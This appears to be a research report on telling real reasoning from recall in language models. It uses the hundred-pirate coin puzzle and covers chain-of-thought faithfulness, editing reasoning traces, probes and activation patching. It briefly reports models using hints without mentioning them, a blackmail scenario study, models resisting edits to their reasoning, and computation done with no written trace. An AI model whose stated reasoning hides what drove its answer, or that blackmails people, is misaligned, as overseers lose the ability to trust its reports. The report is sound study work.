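The benchmark is less informative about whether a model would find the steps unaided, because the prompts included strategies from human experts and, for most models, set out the questions in order. Lin and colleagues gave reasoning models looser instructions because they had found that too much structure could hurt these models' performance. The benchmark also scores the smaller questions and the game results separately, and neither score measures whether a move followed from the model's own answers. In Surround, a model could correctly identify the only safe direction, then steer into a wall and still get full marks for the smaller questions on that turn.

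Boye and Moëll instead gave 50 word problems, most of them newly written, to eight models, and Boye, an experienced teacher, marked all 400 complete solutions by hand. In 21 cases the answer was right but the solution was wrong. They report this as 5% of all answers, but the share of right answers is more useful because a tester might wrongly trust those. Of the 211 right answers, about one in ten had a faulty solution. The share was 19% for the four models without extended reasoning and 7% for the four reasoning models. In six other cases the solution was essentially right, but a calculation slip led to a wrong answer.

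In the problem that produced the most right answers with wrong solutions, models had to decide whether the numbers 1 to 12 can go on the edges of a cube, one on each, so that the four edges of every face have the same total. Each edge belongs to two faces, so the six face totals add up to twice 78, or 156, and each face would need 26. Several models stopped there and answered that it was possible. But the division only shows that 26 is the only total that could work. With the numbers 1 to 11 and 120, the same calculation gives 62 for each face, which is impossible because two of the faces include the edge with 120. A complete proof needs an arrangement that works, and only o3-mini found one.

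Another problem adds a fourth square at the right end of the top row of a tic-tac-toe board. Four models correctly answered that the first player can win, but none gave a complete winning strategy, and some of their strategies would have led to a draw or even a loss. These models gave the right answer for the whole game without correct results for the later positions.

Boye and Moëll's own solution to this problem also misses some replies. They write that after the first player takes the third square of the top row, the second player has to take the second square. But taking either end of the row also stops the immediate threat. The first player still wins by taking the second square, which forces the opponent to take the other end, and then taking the centre, which threatens two lines at once. Even an experienced marker can overlook a branch, so a program should compute the answer key whenever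 the game is small enough.

Most of the models in both studies date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models probably make fewer errors. For example, Lin and colleagues found that models struggled with tic-tac-toe, but the frontier models that Rada and Lisý tested in 2026 played it almost perfectly.

### One hundred pirates and 10,000 coins

A more recent example is *The Perfectly Logical Pirates*, which GPT-6 Astra Pro wrote in September 2026 for a web page called *Logic Puzzles*. It solves the puzzle for 100 pirates and 10,000 coins under the usual voting rules. The solution numbers the pirates from the strongest, but this report still numbers them from the meekest, so the first proposer is P100.

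The answer correctly has P100 keep 9,951 coins and give one each to 49 others (P98, P96 and so on down to P2). P100 needs 50 votes, including his own, so he has to buy 49. None of the others would go overboard if his proposal failed, so each of those votes costs at least one coin, which leaves him at most 9,951 of the 10,000.

The solution correctly calculates the stages with two, three and four pirates, then moves to the last stage with the words "The pattern continues". It explains that each proposer buys the votes of pirates who would otherwise get nothing, and that one coin is enough for each. It also shows that P100 can't do better, provided the 99-pirate stage is as described. But it doesn't prove that the pattern carries over from *n* pirates to *n* + 1, so it asserts the stages from five to 99 without deriving them.

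The missing step is to count the votes that the next proposer can buy for one coin each. Suppose that with *n* pirates left, the proposer P*n* gives one coin each to every second pirate below him, starting with P(*n* − 2), and keeps the rest. The pirates who get nothing are P(*n* − 1), P(*n* − 3) and so on. If *n* is even, there are *n*/2 of them. With *n* + 1 pirates, the next proposer needs *n*/2 + 1 votes, including his own, so he has to buy *n*/2. If *n* is odd, (*n* − 1)/2 pirates get nothing, and the next proposer needs (*n* + 1)/2 votes, so he has to buy (*n* − 1)/2.

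Either way, he needs to buy as many votes as there are pirates who would otherwise get nothing. Their votes cost one coin each and all others cost at least two, so he buys theirs, and the pattern holds for *n* + 1. The pattern starts with two pirates, when P2 keeps everything and P1 gets nothing, and repeating the argument 98 times extends it to 100 pirates.

This proof also shows when the pattern fails. The next proposer must be able to afford the votes, and P*n* must have at least one coin left for himself, or his vote would cost only one coin. With 10,000 coins, both conditions hold easily. With 48 coins, P100 can't pay for 49 votes, but he survives with nothing, like P204 in the puzzle with 100 coins, because P99 would die if the proposal failed and so votes for it without payment. A solver who merely extended the pattern might conclude that P100 dies. Giving the model this version would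 test whether it had understood the step that its solution left out.

Leaving out the step from *n* to *n* + 1 isn't a serious fault in a short explanation. Many teachers would accept the omission, and Ferguson also generalises after labelling a few piles of stones. A tester should still mark the stages from five to 99 as asserted, and ask for the missing step if the proof matters.

The example is weak evidence about how GPT-6 Astra Pro solves such puzzles, because it is one solution to one famous puzzle and doesn't show how often the model would succeed. The model's historical note cites Stewart's 1999 column, so it is hard to rule out that the model already knew the solution pattern, though it may have found the column by searching. The unusual numbers make it less likely that the model recalled the answer itself, but a solver who remembered the rule would only have to subtract 49 from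 10,000, and could then add the small cases as an explanation.

### Faults behind a correct answer

*The Perfectly Logical Pirates* gives the answer in its first line and the argument afterwards. This is normal in a finished explanation, and the model may have worked through the puzzle before writing it. But if a model answers immediately and then explains, the explanation can't have contributed to the answer, because a language model writes its text in order. This applies to the models without extended reasoning in *Beyond Memorization*, where the prompts asked for the answer first.

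With a reasoning model, the tester should look for where the answer first appears in the reasoning. If "98" appears before the model has considered two pirates, the model may have remembered it and then written a derivation that reaches it, or it may have made a guess that it was prepared to abandon. A variant with a different answer helps separate these cases, because a model that is checking its guess should reject 98 when the stages lead to 97.

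Some written solutions cite a theorem instead of doing the calculation. In the stone game, a model might write that Zermelo's theorem guarantees the first player a win, so the first player should take one stone. But the theorem guarantees only that one of the players can force a win. With 20 stones, the theorem still applies, but it is the second player who can force the win. Similarly, "by backward induction, P5 keeps 98 coins" names the method without using it. A theorem can replace a calculation if the model shows that the theorem's conditions hold and that it settles the question, so the tester should check both.

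Wrong steps are easiest to miss when they don't affect the result, as in the invented solution where P4 pays two coins to P1. Such mistakes are especially hard to notice in games with only two possible results. Suppose a model writes that a player who faces six stones wins by taking three. The player can win from six, but only by taking two and leaving four. Taking three leaves three, and the opponent wins by taking them all. The tester should therefore ask for the winning move at each stage, as well as whether the position is won or lost.

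A harmless mistake isn't always a sign of recall, since a model may miscopy a number and later use the right one, or correct an error without mentioning it. The tester can learn more by running the same puzzle several times. Occasional slips should appear at different stages, but a model that skips the same calculation every time and still reaches the famous answer probably isn't relying on that calculation.

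### A correct working may not have produced the answer

A model can recall the steps of a solution as well as its answer. Stewart's column goes through the small crews one at a time, and a model that has learned such an account could reproduce every step without calculating any of them and still get full marks in the table. The tester should therefore mark the reasoning on variants in which the steps themselves change, such as the one where a proposal needs more than half of the votes.

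Even when a new variant of a puzzle makes recall of the whole text unlikely, the model may settle on an answer through calculations inside the network and then write a sound argument for it. A chess player may likewise see the right move at once and work out the reasons afterwards. Training that rewards only the final answer, as DeepSeek-AI used for R1-Zero, does not directly reward the model for writing steps that match the calculations inside the network.

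Marking the written reasoning against an answer key doesn't show whether the model's answer depended on that reasoning. To find out, the tester has to change the text, for example by replacing P4's division with a wrong one and letting the model continue from there.

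## Changing or removing the written reasoning

Changing the written reasoning tests its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects the process that produced the answer. If a model works out P5's proposal from the P4 division it has just written, replacing that division with a false one should change the proposal to one the tester can compute in advance. If the model needs the text, cutting it short or replacing it with meaningless filler should make the answer worse.

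Before the model continues from the edited solution, the tester has to delete everything after the changed stage, because that part contains the original answer. The tester also has to delete any earlier mention of that answer.

Some models don't let users edit their written reasoning and have them continue from it. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) note in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that users can't write the start of an answer for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. A tester could instead put the edited solution in the prompt and ask the model to finish it, but that shows only whether the model can use someone else's working.

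### Editing the four-pirate stage

The table shows what P5 should propose after each of three edits to P4's division. As before, a pirate's vote costs one coin more than that pirate would get if the proposal failed, and P5 has to buy two votes.

| P4's division in the text | Price of P3's, P2's and P1's votes | P5's division if it follows the text |
|---|---|---|
| 99, 0, 1, 0 (correct) | 1, 2, 1 | 98, 0, 1, 0, 1 |
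| 99, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 98, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| 90, 2, 3, 5 | 3, 4, 6 | 93, 0, 3, 4, 0 |
| 97, 0, 3, 0 | 1, 4, 1 | 98, 0, 1, 0, 1 |

The division 99, 0, 0, 1 looks like a natural slip, in which P4 pays the wrong pirate. P5 still keeps 98 coins, so the tester has to ask for the full division to see the effect. The division 90, 2, 3, 5 changes P5's share, but the overpayment is easier to notice. The last row is a control in which P4 overpays P2. P5 doesn't need P2's vote, so the answer should stay the same. If it changes, the edit has probably disrupted the model's processing.

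Suppose the tester changes P4's division to 99, 0, 0, 1 and the model then proposes 98, 0, 1, 1, 0 for P5. That proposal follows from the edit and is neither the famous answer nor a likely guess, so it is good evidence that the model computed the last stage from the text. The model may still have remembered the earlier stages. Editing an earlier stage tests more of the chain. If P3's division becomes 99, 1, 0, a model that relies on the text should give 99, 0, 0, 1 for P4 and then 98, 0, 1, 1, 0 for P5.

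The model may instead notice the mistake. It might write that P1 would refuse one coin from P4 because he would get one from P3 anyway, and then restore the correct division. A correction with the right reason shows that the model can check a stage against the rules. But a model that remembers the whole solution could also spot a line that doesn't match it, so a correction is stronger evidence of checking when the puzzle is a variant with unfamiliar stages.

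If the model gives the usual 98, 0, 1, 0, 1 without comment, its answer didn't depend on the P4 division in the text. It may have recalled the famous answer or recomputed the stage without writing it down. A model that openly corrects the division gives the same final answer, so the tester has to read the continuation to see whether the model made a correction. The tester should also repeat each edit and count how often each outcome occurs.

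### Truncated and corrupted reasoning in 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried several such changes in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's reasoning averaged only about four sentences.

The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of elementary science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

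In another test, a second model put a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, and the original model continued from there. One problem said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the edited text said 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

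The researchers counted any change of answer as a sign that the model used its written reasoning. The television example shows why it is better to predict exactly which answer the edit should produce. The model's calculation followed the edit exactly, but the answer options obscured this, so the final choice alone would look like confusion. The pirate puzzle avoids this problem because the model can write any division.

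Lanham and colleagues also found that the model's answers tended to depend more on its written reasoning when that reasoning improved its accuracy. Reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on the algebra problems, but on the easiest science questions the model scored 96% with or without reasoning. A set of logic questions didn't fit this pattern, because reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other set except algebra.

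Larger models usually relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. In a separate test with sums, the models relied less on the reasoning when the sums were easier. The five-pirate puzzle may be so easy for a current reasoning model that editing a stage has little effect, in which case longer or less regular puzzles would be a better test.

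### Ciphers and likely answers

A remembered answer can also compete with the written steps. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) studied this in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* by asking GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 to decode words written in shift ciphers, one letter at a time. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so with a shift of three, CAT becomes FDW.

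GPT-4 averaged 32% accuracy at decoding shift ciphers when it wrote out its steps, but got every word wrong at most shifts when it didn't. With written steps, its accuracy fell as the shift grew towards 12, then recovered as the shift approached 25, which a solver can undo by moving each letter forward by one. We would expect this pattern from a solver that counts through the alphabet and sometimes miscounts.

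But accuracy also jumped at a shift of 13, which takes the most counting. Internet forums often use that shift to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, so GPT-4 had probably memorised some of its letter pairs. GPT-4 also did better when the decoded text was a common word than when it was a nonsense string.

Each row in the table gives GPT-4's results on 100 words.

| Shift and type of word | Right letters, right answer | Right letters, wrong answer | Wrong letters, right answer | Wrong letters, wrong answer |
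|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, common words | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| 13, nonsense | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |
| 4, common words | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| 4, nonsense | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |

When GPT-4 decoded common words at a shift of 13, it wrote at least one wrong letter before 55 of its 70 right answers. For example, it might write the letters S, T, A and Z and then answer STAY. For nonsense strings at a shift of four, it decoded every letter correctly in 21 cases but still gave a wrong answer in 14 of them.

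GPT-4's accuracy depended on the written letters. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to go through the same steps but write a star in place of each decoded letter, its accuracy fell to about the level without any steps. GPT-4 seems to have used the written letters together with its expectations about likely words.

The same thing could happen in the pirate puzzle, where 98 is the likely answer. If the edited reasoning points to a less familiar division, the model may still give the famous one. The tester can make this less likely by editing the reasoning for a variant in which neither the original answer nor the predicted new one is well known.

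### Which sentences change the outcome

Cutting reasoning short can make an early sentence look unimportant, because the model has not yet done the calculations that sentence leads to. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared this method with another that lets the model finish. For the second method, they restarted the reasoning 100 times from just before a sentence and kept the runs in which the model wrote something with a different meaning there. They then compared the final answers with those from runs that kept the original sentence.

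The researchers tested a 14-billion-parameter model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, on ten hard mathematics problems. Its reasoning averaged 144 sentences. Calculations appeared to matter most when the researchers forced an immediate answer, but sentences that set a plan or went back over an earlier step mattered more when they let the model finish. A calculation often follows almost inevitably from the plan, so the model does it again if the researchers remove it.

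One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit usually corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's initial estimate was 20. But the leading 6 needs only three (110), so the correct answer is 19. In its thirteenth sentence, the model began converting the number to decimal, which led it to 419,430 and then to 19. That sentence sharply raised the chance of a correct final answer, but the researchers would have missed its importance if they had made the model answer immediately after it.

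In a pirate solution, the sentence "Start with two pirates" may affect the answer more than the division of coins at any one stage. The tester can check this by giving the model a variant of the puzzle and restarting its solution from just before that sentence. If the model sometimes writes "This is the standard pirate puzzle" instead and then answers 98, the choice of method matters more than the arithmetic. Bogdan and colleagues call their work preliminary and didn't formally study how models correct errors. This limitation matters here because a stage can look unimportant if the model is able to repair an error in it.

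### Text that helps without fitting the problem

Even when a model does much better with intermediate text, the text may not mean what it appears to. For *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They trained one model on only 500,000 mazes and their solutions. They also gave another the steps that a standard search algorithm took to solve each maze. For a third, they shuffled these records so that each maze came with the steps for an unrelated one.

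On new mazes of the same type, the model trained on solutions alone solved 10.0%, the model trained on correct steps solved 79.9%, and the model trained on shuffled steps solved 83.3%. On mazes generated by another method, the model trained on shuffled steps solved 89.1%, while the one trained on correct steps solved 56.2%. The models trained on shuffled steps never wrote a valid search for the maze they were given, even when they solved it.

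So an improvement in accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the method its written steps describe. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the text helps because it is consistent, not because it is correct. It is less clear why consistent but irrelevant steps should help so much.

These models differ greatly from a language model that writes out a solution to the pirate puzzle in English. They were trained only on mazes, and the shuffled records encouraged them to ignore what the steps meant. The researchers got broadly similar results when they further trained an ordinary language model with eight billion parameters, but that training also rewarded irrelevant steps. The experiments show that models can ignore the meaning of their written steps, but they don't measure how often commercial reasoning models do so. Testing a particular model requires editing its reasoning and predicting the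 result beforehand, because comparing accuracy with and without the text would not show whether the model uses what the steps mean.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning can also omit something that influenced the answer. To test for this, researchers add a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". When the model switches to the suggested answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and concluded that reasoning models often use hints without mentioning them.

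Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out a hint makes an explanation incomplete, not necessarily false. They repeated the test with three small models and found that the reasoning didn't mention the hint for at least 80% of the switched answers. But when they replaced that reasoning with three dots, the answer changed again more than 20% of the time in many settings and 60% of the time in one. The reasoning had therefore contributed to those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

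Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 answers mentioned it rose to almost 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. They take the rise as a sign that the models had left the hint out for brevity. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its answers will mention it at least once in 16 tries about 89% of the time, and a reader normally sees only one answer. For two less obvious kinds of hint, repeated tries made little difference.

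Reasoning models may be more faithful than models without extended reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful, but that study used only hints that appealed to the user's opinion.

The pirate puzzle makes the hint test more informative, because a program can check every stage. Suppose indifferent pirates vote in favour, so P5 should keep all 100 coins, but the prompt says a professor thinks P5 keeps 98. If the model answers 98, its reasoning must contain a wrong stage or jump to a conclusion that doesn't follow. The tester can find the error whether or not the model mentions the professor. A famous answer can influence a model the same way without a hint, so running the variant with and without the professor shows how much the hint adds.

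### The objection that edited text is unnatural

A model may process an inserted sentence differently from one it wrote itself. If the inserted sentence doesn't change the model's answer, the model's own reasoning may still affect that answer.

Good evidence supports this objection. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences that the researchers wrote by hand, or took from other models or contexts, had almost no effect on what the model did. They often didn't fit the surrounding text, and the model ignored them or quickly changed course. Replacements that the model generated itself at the same point had much larger effects.

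Some models can also detect when someone has altered their reasoning. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 distinguished altered from unaltered reasoning with 67.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and resisted the change in 48.6% of cases. With the most effective prompting, it detected 95% of the alterations. These alterations reversed the model's stated preferences, and such reversals may be easier to detect than one false number in a calculation.

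A reasoning model may recover from a bad step even if it does not detect interference. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested seven kinds of disruption on open models for *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* The models usually recovered, though less often when the disruption came early. Expressions of doubt helped them recover. Rewording the text removed many of these expressions and lowered accuracy, whereas Lanham and colleagues had found that rewording made almost no difference to their 2023 model. Irrelevant or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of the reasoning, so a tight length limit may cut off a recovery.

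*LIFT* (2025) notes that cutting reasoning short avoids the distortion that adding an unnatural step can cause. But asking the model for an answer halfway through is also unusual, and it makes early sentences seem less important than they are, as the binary-digit problem showed.

Another reply is to use the model's own mistakes. When the model writes a wrong P4 division, the tester can check whether its P5 division follows from it. A strong model may make too few mistakes on the five-pirate puzzle, but a longer puzzle should produce more. The tester can also correct a mistake and see whether the answer improves. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) includes corrections of this kind, on tasks where a fixed rule determines how each change should affect the answer.

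Predicting the exact answer an edit should produce also helps. If an odd sentence merely confuses a model, its answers should vary rather than settle on 98, 0, 1, 1, 0. The objection that the edit confused the model is therefore weak when the answer follows the edit, and much stronger when the answer stays the same.

Even when editing the written reasoning changes a model's answer as predicted, the result can overstate how much the model relies on that text. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), the standard text-editing test gave a faithfulness score of 88.2%, 11.4 points higher than the score from changing the model's internal state on the same items.

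### Answering with no written reasoning

The most drastic change is to remove all the written reasoning and have the model answer immediately. If the model still answers correctly, it may have recalled the answer or worked it out internally. The second explanation is more or less plausible depending on how many steps the model can do without writing them down.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured this in *The Depth Ceiling* with a path-finding task. Several paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The model receives a list of all the links and the end point of one path, and has to name the first point on that path. The paths look alike from the centre, so a solver has to trace the links, and the simplest way is to work back from the end.

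With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 solved paths of five steps, or seven when the prompt included solved examples. Xu and colleagues counted a length as solved if the model did clearly better than guessing with at least one number of paths, so seven steps is closer to the most it can do than to what it does reliably. Models the researchers trained to write out the path backwards solved paths of 20 steps.

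Baherwani and colleagues gave 13 models arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations and had them answer immediately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, with and without the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler before the answer.

| Model | No filler | Counting from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 |
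| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 |

The researchers generated the problems themselves, so recalled answers can't explain these scores. They couldn't write the start of GPT-5.5's and Opus 4.6's answers, and they caution that selection effects may have distorted those models' figures as a result. Even so, GPT-5.5 evidently did several dependent calculations without writing them down.

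Gains from filler are a recent result. Lanham and colleagues found none when they replaced their model's reasoning with dots, but in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 counting tokens raised the open model Kimi's accuracy on adding two remembered numbers from 27.3% to 35.6%. The filler is the same for every question, so it carries no information about the problem, but it may give the model room for more computation. Extra computation can't fully explain the gain, because in one of Baherwani and colleagues' experiments it persisted even when the filler couldn't draw on the question. A tester who uses filler should therefore compare three conditions: full reasoning, filler and no text at all.

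The number of steps a language model can do without writing them down should be limited, because the model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of earlier ones. A long enough chain of steps that depend on one another therefore has to pass through the written text, as Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. But models may not be close to that limit yet. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026), a change in training let models do at least five times as many unwritten steps.

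The five-pirate puzzle has only four stages after the case with one pirate. Each stage takes more work than tracing a link, because the solver has to calculate how many coins it takes to win several votes. But a strong current model could plausibly complete all four stages without writing out its reasoning, so an immediate answer of 98 doesn't prove that the model recalled it.

A fresh, irregular puzzle of the same size can help tell the two explanations apart. Suppose the number of votes that a proposal needs, including the proposer's own, differs from stage to stage:

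| Pirates left | Votes needed | Correct division |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100, 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 100, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 98, 0, 1, 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 95, 0, 1, 2, 2 |

If the three-pirate stage needed two votes instead of one, P5 would keep 94 coins. A program can generate many such puzzles by choosing the numbers of votes at random. For a fair comparison, the standard puzzle should also list the votes needed at each stage, which are 1, 2, 2 and 3.

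Suppose a model solves both the standard puzzle and the irregular ones with reasoning switched on. If it still solves the standard puzzle every time with reasoning switched off, but hardly ever solves the irregular ones, it is probably recalling the standard answer. If it also solves the irregular ones without writing, it must be computing the answers internally, because it has none to recall. Adding more pirates should eventually make this unwritten computation fail, while a remembered formula would keep working on the standard puzzle.

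A model that can compute the irregular puzzles may still recall 98 for the famous one. To check, the tester can change one number in the standard list, so that the four-pirate stage needs three votes instead of two. P4 would then propose 97, 0, 1, 2, and P5 would propose 97, 0, 1, 2, 0. If the model answers 98 with reasoning switched off and 97 with it on, it probably needs the written steps to avoid giving the answer it remembers.

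## Looking inside the network and at its training data

When a model writes no steps, there is no written reasoning to edit, so researchers have to examine the network itself to learn how it reaches an answer. Language models are usually transformers, networks that represent each token by a long list of numbers and update these lists layer by layer. In each layer, attention copies information from one token's list to another's. Researchers can read and change these numbers, which make up the network's internal activity.

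Researchers train a small program called a probe to read a value from a model's internal activity. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model playing the stone game has worked out that a pile of four is lost. The tester records the model's activity on many versions of the game, labels each version by whether four is lost, and trains the probe to predict the label from the activity. If the probe also predicts the label correctly on new versions, the activity contains information about whether four is lost.

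A pile of four stones is lost for the player to move when players may take 1, 2 or 3 stones, but won when they may take 1, 3 or 4. A probe trained on only those two sets of rules could succeed just by detecting which moves the prompt lists, so the versions of the game need more varied rules.

A network may contain information that it doesn't use. To check, researchers alter the network's internal activity and see whether the output changes. In a common method, activation patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy part of the activity from one run into the other. This can provide the evidence that Geiger and colleagues' standard requires, such as the network's verdict on 21 stones flipping when researchers flip its internal representation of four stones as a lost position.

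A probe can read information from a model's activity even when altering that activity doesn't change the output. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied rhyming couplets in three families of open models. In all three, probes could read the coming rhyme at the end of the first line, but altering the activity there affected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. Throughout the second line, the other models relied on the word they had to rhyme with.

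### A small network that works back from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) describe the clearest case of a network working backward in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*. They trained a six-layer transformer on 150,000 branching trees of 16 nodes each. The network is given a list of a tree's links, its root and one end point as the goal, and must write the path from the root to the goal. It was right on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees, without writing out any reasoning first.

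Suppose the path is 3, 7, 2, 9, with 3 as the root and 9 as the goal. At the root, the network can't tell which branch leads to 9 without looking further. From 9, there is only one way back. The network proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Layer 1 stores the two ends of each link together, so that later layers can look up a link by its end and retrieve its start. It also copies the goal, 9, to the position where the network will write the next node.
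2. Layer 2 looks up the link that ends at 9 and retrieves 2.
3. Layer 3 looks up the link that ends at 2 and retrieves 7.
4. Layer 4 looks up the link that ends at 7 and retrieves 3, the root. The network then writes 7.

Each layer after the first can go back one link, so this method covers at most five links. For longer paths, the network also works back from other nodes at the same time, stores the partial paths at spare token positions, and joins them. When that isn't enough, it uses a rule of thumb, favouring branches that don't end at the next node.

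Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account on pairs of trees that had the same node at a given distance above the goal. They copied the output of the layer that should find that node from the model's run on one tree into its run on the other. If the account is right, this should make no difference, and it made almost none for paths of up to five links. Altering the stored partial paths had no effect for paths of up to four links but a large effect for paths of more than five.

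The experiment shows that a transformer can chain several results backward without writing them down. Because each node has only one link back, the network never has to compare options, so this is not yet backward induction, which requires a choice at each stage. In the pirate puzzle, for example, every stage requires finding the cheapest votes.

### A path that is easy only from the end

Brinkmann's network learned to work backward when it was trained to predict the next node, but this kind of training can also fail. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) used a task much like the one Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, in which several paths lead out from a centre. The network has to write the whole path to a given end point, not just its first node. The easy method is again to trace the path back from its end.

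During training, the network predicts each node after seeing the correct nodes before it. Once it has seen the first node after the centre, it can predict the rest by following the links outward, which needs no planning. It soon learns this shortcut, which leaves only the first node to learn. Predicting that node requires tracing the whole path back, and training doesn't reward the network for learning only part of that method.

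Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 examples until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new examples, the networks found the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is around 20% of the time with five paths. When given a randomly chosen first node, they almost always followed that path to its end, even if it was the wrong one. But networks trained to write the path in reverse learned the task, even with no previous training.

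Brinkmann's network may have avoided this trap because its trees fork in many places. It had to choose a branch near the goal as well as at the root, and a choice near the goal requires working back only one or two steps. The network could have learned the method gradually from these easier choices.

The order in which training texts present the steps and answer of a solution may therefore matter. A page that solves the pirate puzzle for two, three and four pirates before it reaches five gives each result just before using it to work out the next. A model trained to predict the next word on such a page can learn how to get from one stage to the next. If a page opens with "P5 keeps 98 coins", the model has to predict 98 before any working appears, and the easiest way to do that is to memorise it.

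Despite this failure, models trained on next-word prediction may still be able to plan. GPT-5.4 solved paths of five steps without writing anything down. A reasoning model can also write the path backward from the end and then reverse it. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that even a one-layer transformer can solve a similar problem this way.

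### Later moves in a chess network

In chess, unlike these path-finding tasks, two opposing players make choices. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. The full program searches through future moves, but the researchers used the network alone, which chooses a move without searching. The network processes each square of the board like a token.

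The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity for the h4 square should affect whether it moves the knight.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position and copied the resulting activity into the original run, one square at a time. On average, replacing the activity at the third move's destination square (h4 in the example) lowered the odds of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. Replacing it at most other squares had much less effect. A probe could also read the third move's destination from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random settings.

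Jenner and colleagues looked at only one line of play per puzzle, so they didn't show that the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) used puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as we would expect if it were comparing them. Cruz also found traces of the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh.

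Comparing lines is closer to backward induction, but backward induction also depends on the opponent's best reply. In both studies, altering the destination square of that reply had little direct effect when it differed from the squares of the player's own moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

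A network can also find the right move and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which it had the right move at some layer but ended up with a different, usually quieter move. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described still worked in these puzzles. When the researchers altered the network's activity to make it less cautious, it solved 71.7% of them.

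Similarly, in the pirate puzzle, a language model could work out that P5 keeps 97 coins under the changed threshold, but the familiar 98 could then override that result in the last layers. In that case, a wrong answer of 98 would show that the model gave a recalled answer, but not that it had failed to do the induction. Sandmann and colleagues cite related findings that misleading examples in a language model's prompt override a correct answer from earlier layers.

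### Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic dated October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from components that often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Texas. They traced how these components affected one another, then tested their conclusions by altering the same concepts in the real model.

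One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Haiku answered "Austin" without writing any steps. Inside the model, Dallas activated Texas, and Texas together with "capital" led to Austin. When the researchers replaced Texas with California, the answer changed to Sacramento, so the answer depended on an intermediate result. But they also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which may be a memorised association. A model can therefore use a shortcut and a chain of steps at the same time, although the chain in this case consists of two recalled facts.

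Haiku also completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The components for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. Haiku ended that line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that word, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, inserting a planned word made Haiku end the line with it 70% of the time. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

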